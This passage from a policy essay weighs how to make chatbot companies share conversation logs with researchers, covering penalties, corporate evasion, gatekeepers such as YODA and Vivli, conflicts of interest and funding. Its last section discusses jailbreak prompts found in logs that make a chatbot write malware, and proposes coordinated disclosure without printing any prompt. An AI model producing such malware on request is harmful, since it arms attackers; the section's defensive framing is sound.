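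Suppose it would cost a chatbot company $20 million a year to share its logs, and the company's permit is worth $5 billion. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| Threat | *p* | F | *q* | pF + qV | Does the company share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huge fine, hardly ever imposed | 1% | $500 million | 0 | $5 million | No |
| Smaller fine, usually imposed | 80% | $50 million | 0 | $40 million | Yes |
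| Huge fine, plus revocation that almost nobody expects | 1% | $500 million | 0.1% | $10 million | No |
| Huge fine, plus a small but real chance of revocation | 1% | $500 million | 2% | $105 million | Yes |

The smaller fine is a tenth the size of the larger one but has eight times the effect, because the company expects to pay it. The FDA has never fined anyone for withholding trial results, so its position is close to the first row.

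With the huge fine in place, a *q* of just over 0.3% would be enough in this model for the threat of revocation to make the company share. But the regulator has to persuade the company that it might really close the service. Suppose ten million people use the chatbot, and each would pay $10 a month to keep it. A one-month closure would cost them $100 million, five times what the company saves in a year by refusing. Hospitals and businesses that had built the chatbot into their software might have nothing to replace it with. Officials would be imposing these losses on people who had broken no rule, for research that might find nothing wrong.

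The company can work this out too, so it may estimate *q* as close to zero. The threat of revocation is most believable against a small service with good competitors. New York could suspend most of Uber's bases in 2015 because passengers could still get a ride. But a small service also has the fewest conversations to study.

Delay also saves the company money, about $55,000 a day if sharing costs $20 million a year. If the company sees only an even chance of having to pay a daily fine, the fine must exceed $110,000 to make delay unprofitable. The $15,000 a day in California's social media law comes to about $5.5 million a year for a single violation, so this company would rather pay the fine than share. The X case suggests that fines can also be slow to come, since the European Commission took more than two years to impose one.

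A government can reduce C as well as raise the penalties. A standard file format, secure storage and some legal protection for companies that report honestly would make sharing cheaper. If they cut the cost from $20 million to $4 million, even the rarely imposed fine in the first row would be enough.

The model assumes that the company weighs the consequences of missing a deadline and that the regulator wants the data. Some companies will miss a deadline because they are disorganised, and a reminder may work better on them than a threat. In Massachusetts, the regulator itself delayed the gambling data for years, so a higher penalty for casinos would not have helped.

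### Penalties that grow

A regulator that cannot believably close a service needs smaller penalties that it would actually use. It could apply them in order, for example on this timetable:

| Sanction | When it starts | What the company loses | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public listing | The day after the deadline | Some of its reputation | Nothing |
| Daily fine | After 30 days | Money, in growing amounts | Little or nothing |
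| Bar on new releases | After 90 days | Income from new models and features | Improvements to the service |
| No renewal | When the permit expires | The right to operate | The service |

A public list that shows only deadlines and delivery dates costs almost nothing and needs no hearing. It works best on companies that sell to hospitals, banks and governments, whose buyers may check it, but a company whose customers don't care can ignore it.

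Daily fines penalize delay only if they start automatically. If an official must first decide to send a formal notice, as at the FDA, the company may delay in the hope that no notice is sent. The law could start the fine on a fixed date and let the company apply to have it lifted. Setting the fine as a share of revenue would also keep it from being trivial for a large company or ruinous for a small one.

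A bar on new releases is probably the strongest penalty a regulator could use against a popular chatbot. If a new model would bring in an extra $2 million in daily profit, a 30-day delay would cost the company $60 million, three times its yearly cost of sharing. Users would keep the model they already had. The rule would need an exception for security and safety fixes, and it would have to define "new release" so that the company could not avoid the bar by calling a new model an update. It might also face a First Amendment challenge, since courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are the company's speech.

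If renewing a permit depends on delivering data, the company must show that it has delivered, whereas to revoke a permit the regulator must open a case and win it. Officials would still hesitate to let a popular service close, so they could renew the permit for only three months, or let the company serve existing customers but not accept new ones. The company should have to prove only that it delivered usable data on time. Otherwise it could lose its permit because a regulator was slow to pass the data on.

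### Evasion short of refusal

Few companies will openly refuse to share data if they can comply badly instead. The simplest way to do this is to delay, by asking for clarification, objecting to each request in turn or promising the data next month. A public log of when each request arrived, when the company replied and when researchers received the data would show these delays and whether the company or the regulator was at fault.

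Incomplete data are harder to spot, because researchers cannot see what is missing. The regulator can compare the number of conversations in the logs with the company's billing records and the user figures it gives investors. It can also have testers hold conversations with the chatbot and later check whether the logs contain them. If a company leaves out a share *m* of its conversations at random, the chance that at least one of *n* test conversations is missing is

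1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

If 5% of conversations were missing, 60 test conversations would reveal a gap about 95% of the time. A company might hide only embarrassing conversations, so some tests should ask for dangerous advice. Testers should use ordinary accounts that the company cannot easily recognise. If researchers receive only a sample, an auditor has to look for the test conversations in the full logs. The auditor should also draw the sample, so that the company cannot choose it.

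A company can also deliver all the data in an unusable form, such as scanned pages, unexplained codes or text with most of the words blacked out. Software can reject files in the wrong format on arrival. An auditor could check the redactions by comparing 200 randomly chosen original conversations with the versions researchers received. A short trial analysis, in which an outside team tries to reproduce a few totals the company has already reported, would catch much of the rest. If the team cannot reproduce them, the delivery should count as late.

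A company could comply fully and still have little to share if it shortened the time it keeps logs. Because early deletion also protects users, the condition could require the company to keep only a random 1% of eligible conversations, encrypted, for a year. Services designed never to hold readable logs would need separate treatment. Auditors could check the deletion settings, look at the dates of the oldest records and search for old test conversations. The company should also have to announce any change to its retention period in advance, so that a sudden cut after an incident would be obvious.

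Finally, a company can avoid the rule by changing its product or where and how it sells it. In the tobacco case, the First Circuit noted that some companies facing earlier disclosure rules had apparently left the market or changed their recipes to avoid naming certain ingredients. An AI company could withhold a new feature from one state, sell through a reseller, or split its service so that each part falls below a size threshold. A law can reduce such avoidance by counting users where they live and adding together all services that run on the same company's models. Testers in different places can compare which versions and features they are offered.

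Leaving a market is legal and easy to detect, but hard to prevent. If a small state brings a company $10 million a year in profit and sharing costs $20 million, the company will leave. If ten such states accepted the same data in the same format, the company would lose $100 million a year by leaving them all, so it would have a good reason to stay.

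## Who should vet the researchers, hold the data and pay?

Even if every AI company delivered its logs on time, someone would have to choose the researchers, keep the records safe and check what they take away. The company or the regulator could do this, or the law could assign it to an intermediary separate from both. All three have controlled access to other kinds of data.

### The company as gatekeeper

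In spring 2020 Meta began working with academics on a study of how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. The founders of Social Science One, which arranges partnerships between academics and industry, recommended Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker then chose 15 other academics, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

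Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the project's official observer, followed it for three years and attended more than 500 hours of meetings. He described the arrangement in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company and had the final say on the design of the research and the interpretation of the results. They could not have individual users' raw data, so they checked the code and watched over a shared screen while Meta's staff ran it.

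Meta could reject an idea on privacy or legal grounds. It also refused to let the academics invent new features to test, so they studied simpler changes, such as showing people posts in chronological order or having them deactivate their accounts.

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claims that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner called it "independence by permission". He considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not think other companies should copy the arrangement, partly because Meta could steer the project without changing any results. For example, Meta refused to give one team data on who followed whom. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether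 this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

Meta's researchers also suggested finishing four experiments first, and told Wagner that these were the least likely to find large effects. They were also the easiest to analyse, so the suggestion may have been innocent. But when the papers came out in July 2023, many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for the state of US politics. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, described the papers as further evidence that the platforms' main features do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. *Science*, which had published three of the papers, objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal.

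### A feed that changed during the experiment

In one of the four papers, Andrew Guess and colleagues tested the algorithm that ranks posts on Facebook. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, some users saw posts in reverse chronological order while a control group kept the usual feed. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the usual feed, so the algorithm seemed to be reducing people's exposure to misinformation.

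But Meta made 63 emergency changes to the usual feed during the experiment, to reduce the spread of false claims of voter fraud. The paper did not report them, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They used a separate dataset from Meta to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election on 3 November.

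A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the 24% drop affected the usual feed only from 3 November, which was 51 of the experiment's 91 days, then without it the gap between the two feeds would have been

1 − 0.591 / (1 − 0.24 × 51/91) ≈ 32%,

instead of 40.9%. If the drop had affected the whole experiment, the gap would have been about 22%. Both figures are uncertain, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and some of the drop may have had other causes. Guess and colleagues had also warned that a different ranking system might give different results. Their experiment is still a fair comparison of the two feeds as they ran in those three months, but it is a poor guide to what Facebook's algorithm does in an ordinary month.

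An AI company could cause the same problem by updating a model or tightening a filter halfway through a study, even without meaning to influence the result. Researchers therefore need a dated record of every such change. A second source of data also helps. Bagchi and colleagues checked the finding with a dataset that Meta had shared, and Meta did not oversee or review their work. But Meta had not updated the dataset since 2022.

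The Meta project has also been slow. The first papers took more than three years, and the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) discusses one that appeared in July 2026, almost six years after the election. A company can move much faster with a smaller study. Anthropic's pilot used conversations from April and May 2026 and produced results the same year.

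### The regulator as gatekeeper

A regulator can approve a project that the company dislikes, but it may be slow to approve anything. In *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) warned that Ireland's regulator could become a bottleneck, and urged governments to fund such authorities properly and protect their independence. A year later, no researcher in the EU had received non-public data under the DSA.

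Researchers were not fully ready either. Coimisiún na Meán questioned 116 researchers between March and May 2025 for its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Of these, 82% worked at universities and 12% at nongovernmental organisations.

| Answer | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Expected to apply for non-public data | 89% |
| Had legal or contractual support | 74% |
| Had access to a secure environment | 39% |
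| Had full funding for their planned applications | 16% |
| Had no funding for them | 21% |
| Saw secure, stable funding as a barrier | 58% |
| Worried about the application process | 47% |
| Feared legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying platforms | 43% |

The survey spread by word of mouth through research networks, so it probably reached people who were unusually interested in applying. Respondents expected to submit 448 applications in the first six months, but authorities across the EU had received only 49 after nearly seven. People are often too optimistic about their plans, but the lack of money and the late guidance probably also kept some researchers away. A country that sets up a similar system for AI should not base its budget on how many applications researchers say they will submit.

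The survey also gives reason to be wary of leaving the decision to companies. Of the 27 researchers who had used a platform's own access programme, two received all the data they asked for, 16 received some and nine received none.

Making the regulator the gatekeeper has a further drawback for AI logs. If the regulator stores the logs, a government body holds people's conversations about their health, marriages and politics. Even a strict ban on other uses might not reassure someone who fears the police or the immigration authorities.

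### Intermediaries in medicine

Drug companies have shared trial data through intermediaries for more than a decade. The data include a record for each participant, without names, so they are much more detailed than the summary tables in a public registry.

The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project began in 2013. According to Johnson & Johnson's *Yale Open Data Access Project*, the project's reviewers, who include outside academics, decide on each proposal, and the company supplies the data for those they approve. The company cannot reject a researcher for asking a question it dislikes. But it pays for the project through a research grant to Yale, according to a disclosure by Ross (2024), a Yale professor who works on it. Yale could struggle to keep the project going if the grant ended.

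YODA lists more than 500 trials, according to the Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*. By January 2025 it had approved 431 proposals, which had led to 157 publications (Clinical Leader, 2025).

Vivli, a nonprofit, is much larger. On 1 October 2026, it listed 8,711 studies from 59 contributors. It had received 2,233 requests, approved 1,054 and denied 281, and researchers had published 646 papers using its data. Contributors keep more control than Johnson & Johnson has at YODA. Vivli's *Reasons for Denial of Data Requests* lists a project to predict how children and adolescents with depression respond to antidepressants. The request involved three Pfizer studies and, according to Vivli, fell outside Pfizer's data-sharing policy.

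### Why so much shared data goes unused

Applied Clinical Trials' *Duke Clinical Research Institute Announces Study* (2016) reported that researchers had requested data from only 15.5% of the more than 3,000 trials available through YODA and two similar services. A sceptic could conclude that companies would spend heavily on preparing AI logs that mostly go unused.

Use has grown since then. The Publication Plan's *Successes and challenges in data sharing* (2020) reports that outside investigators had used more than 75% of YODA's listed trials. It attributes this partly to YODA publishing descriptions of the trials, so researchers know what they can ask for. Outside researchers may also ask questions that the original teams never would. An analysis presented at the Peer Review Congress found that outsiders wrote nearly a third of the follow-up papers based on trials shared through YODA.

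Many requests still lead nowhere, mostly for reasons other than refusal. Researchers had withdrawn 865 requests to Vivli, three times as many as Vivli had denied. The figures do not show why, but *Data sharing and reuse in clinical research* cites earlier work attributing low output to poor data quality, unsuitable study designs and missing descriptions of the data. An AI company could similarly share a billion conversations that outside researchers cannot use because they do not know what the data fields mean.

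Low use is therefore a good reason not to make companies clean and document all their data in advance. They could publish a description of what they hold and prepare the data once someone has an approved project. But they would have to keep the logs, or at least an encrypted random sample, in the meantime, because a chatbot company may delete a conversation after 30 days, whereas trial records can still be available when a researcher asks for them ten years later.

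### The UK's plans

The UK may create an intermediary for social media data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations that would give researchers access to platforms' data for studies of online safety. *Information for research about online safety matters*, the section of the Act that creates this power, requires both Houses of Parliament to approve the first regulations. In March 2026 a minister said the government had not yet published a consultation on them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026). The consultation was still "forthcoming" in September, so British researchers do not yet have a right to any data under the Act.

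Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded research programme, set up an independent taskforce in 2025. Its June 2026 report, *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (Orben, Dommett and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from Born in Bradford, a long-running health study. Researchers can ask children how long they spend online, but they can't learn from the answers what the children see there.

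The taskforce published its final report on 9 September. Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, summarises its three main proposals:

- clearer legal guidance for researchers who scrape public posts
- a standard way for people to donate their own data
- a statutory intermediary to accredit researchers and manage secure access

*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) explains that an intermediary would take the longest to set up, because the government still has to settle its funding, design and powers. In the meantime, guidance could make scraping less risky. The taskforce also wants a legal defence fund for researchers whom platforms threaten or sue, which would help with the fear of such action that 43% of researchers in the Irish survey expressed.

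*Researchers’ access to information from regulated online services*, a report by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes three models for an intermediary, and the intermediary holds the data in only one of them, the repository model. In another, it runs the system through which researchers reach data that companies host. In the third, it notifies a company that it must supply data for an approved project.

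Project DISCO's *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, a commentary on a technology trade association's website, objects that "online safety matters" could cover a very broad range of data. The concern is reasonable, and a law on AI logs could reduce it by naming the harms researchers may study, though a narrow list would exclude harms nobody has noticed yet.

### Choosing between the three

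| | Company | Regulator | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast if the company wants the study | Very slow so far in the EU | Slow to set up, probably faster afterwards |
| Independence | Weak, because the company can refuse | Strong against companies, weaker against the government | Strong if neither controls its budget or reviewers |
| Cost | The company pays, but only for studies it accepts | Taxpayers or a levy pay for specialist staff | A new institution, which many companies can share |
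| Main risk of misuse | The company favours friendly researchers | Officials use conversations for other purposes | One breach exposes several companies' users |

An intermediary looks like the best choice for AI logs, but it would need a regulator to enforce data sharing. YODA works with companies that have agreed to share, whereas a chatbot company that had not agreed could ignore an intermediary with no legal powers. The intermediary should choose the researchers, and the regulator should penalise companies that withhold data.

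Deciding where to keep the logs is harder. A central store would make it easier to compare several chatbots, but would be an extremely attractive target for hackers and foreign governments. If each company keeps its own logs, there is no central store to steal, but the company may be able to see what researchers search for and prepare its defence. On balance, it seems safer to leave the logs with the companies and have the intermediary run the access system and keep the record of searches.

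### Should nonprofits and journalists qualify?

The DSA lets a civil society group apply for non-public data if it does scientific research, but a newspaper would usually not qualify. The argument for giving access only to research institutions is that they have ethics committees, data protection officers and something to lose. A freelance reporter who leaked a user's conversations might have no employer to discipline them and no money to compensate the victim. Journalists also want to name people and tell their stories, whereas researchers can usually publish totals.

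However, nonprofits and journalists often find harms before universities do, and they are used to publishing things that powerful companies dislike. When reporters identified Thelma Arnold from AOL's search records, they showed how badly AOL had protected its customers. A rule that admitted only universities would also exclude METR, which has studied AI companies' internal records more closely than almost any academic.

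The intermediary could judge applicants by their project and safeguards instead of their employer. A journalist who agreed to work in the secure environment and not to contact anyone found in the logs would pose about the same risk as a professor. A small charity without a data protection officer could borrow one from a partner university or the intermediary. Some journalists would refuse to let anyone check their results before publication, so they would have to rely on published statistics.

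### Researchers with money from AI companies

AI companies support a good deal of academic work on AI through grants, fellowships and free computing. Excluding everyone who has accepted this support would remove many of the people who best understand the systems. Some researchers would have to choose between studying a company's logs and taking the funding they use to pay their students.

But money can influence research even when the funder gives no instructions. A scientist who hopes for another grant may choose a question less likely to upset the funder, or leave an awkward result for a later paper. The Meta academics avoided this by taking no payment, but Wagner pointed out that they could draw on their own institutions' resources, and that researchers in many other countries could not have afforded to do the same.

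Funding from rivals raises a different problem. An academic paid by OpenAI might study Anthropic's logs very critically but also learn things useful to OpenAI. Disclosing the funding does not stop the researcher from passing on Anthropic's secrets.

A workable rule would bar anyone who works for, owns shares in or receives project money from the company or a competitor. Someone with an old or unrelated grant could apply but would have to disclose it, and the intermediary could deny that person access to the most commercially sensitive files. The rule should also cover free computing, since a company that supplies it can withdraw it.

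### Who may delay publication?

A company has a legitimate reason to read a paper before publication. Its engineers may notice that the researchers have misinterpreted a data field, or that an example would identify a customer. If the company finds an error only after publication, the correction will get far less attention than the original claim.

Delay can also make a correct finding useless. If a researcher had discovered on 10 October 2026 that a chatbot was giving voters the wrong polling hours, a 30-day review would have held the paper until 9 November, six days after the US midterm elections. A company that could repeatedly extend the review could hold back a finding until it no longer mattered, even without a veto.

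The company could have 30 days to comment on a paper before publication, but only on factual errors, privacy, trade secrets and security. The intermediary would decide whether to require a change, and the researcher could publish if the intermediary missed the deadline. Seven days should be enough when the paper reports an urgent danger to users. The company could publish its disagreement alongside the paper, which is better than settling the argument in private.

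The regulator should not have a veto either. It may be embarrassed by a finding that it missed a danger, and a government may dislike research on its own use of AI.

### Who pays for secure computing?

Most researchers in the Irish survey did not report having access to a secure environment, so somebody would have to provide one. Using a language model to search millions of conversations costs far more than analysing a spreadsheet.

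Charging researchers would discourage careless requests and make those who benefit pay. But it would favour rich universities, and Boutopoulou notes that smaller institutions and charities already lack the legal and technical help that larger ones have. Foundations can fill some gaps. For Columbia World Projects' *Building Capacity* (2025), more than 120 experts spent a year looking for where public and private money would most improve access to social media data. Still, a foundation can change its priorities after a few years, and the logs would need protection for as long as they existed.

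Companies object that they should not have to pay for research that critics may use against them in court. This objection is serious if the money funds hostile campaigns, but weaker if it funds a computer system that every approved researcher can use. Unlike taxpayers, the companies also profit from the products that create the need for research.

A levy based on revenue would be fairer than charging each company for the studies about it, since per-study charges would punish companies for attracting attention. Massachusetts casinos pay a levy towards research. The state also taxes its resort casinos at 25% of their winnings and puts 5% of that tax, or 1.25% of the winnings, into its public health fund. If the levy were 1.25% of revenue, an AI company with $10 billion in annual revenue would pay $125 million. The cost of a research system is unknown, so a government could start with a much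 lower rate and exempt small companies. The money should go to the intermediary under a budget fixed for several years, so that neither the companies nor a minister could cut it off after an unwelcome paper.

### Findings that would help attackers

A researcher might find in the logs a prompt that reliably gets a chatbot to write working malware. If they publish it, thousands of people could copy it before the company fixes the filter. The prompt may also work on other companies' models, including freely available ones that nobody can recall or update.

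But a prompt in the logs has already worked for at least one person, who may have shared it. Hospitals and banks using the chatbot need to know they are exposed. A company with no deadline may also leave the weakness unfixed, or call a finding a security risk because it is embarrassing.

Software researchers have decades of experience disclosing flaws, and commonly give a company about 90 days to fix one before they publish the details. A similar rule for AI logs could require the researcher to tell the company at once, and the intermediary to warn other developers whose models might share the weakness. The researcher could soon publish the kind of failure, its severity and the versions affected, without the prompt that triggered it.

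Some weaknesses have no reliable fix, so the intermediary would sometimes have to withhold the prompt for longer than 90 days. It should then give the researcher its reasons, let them appeal, and review the decision every few months. It could also publish how many findings it is holding back and when it received each one. This would show whether long delays were becoming routine, and it wouldn't help anyone write malware.
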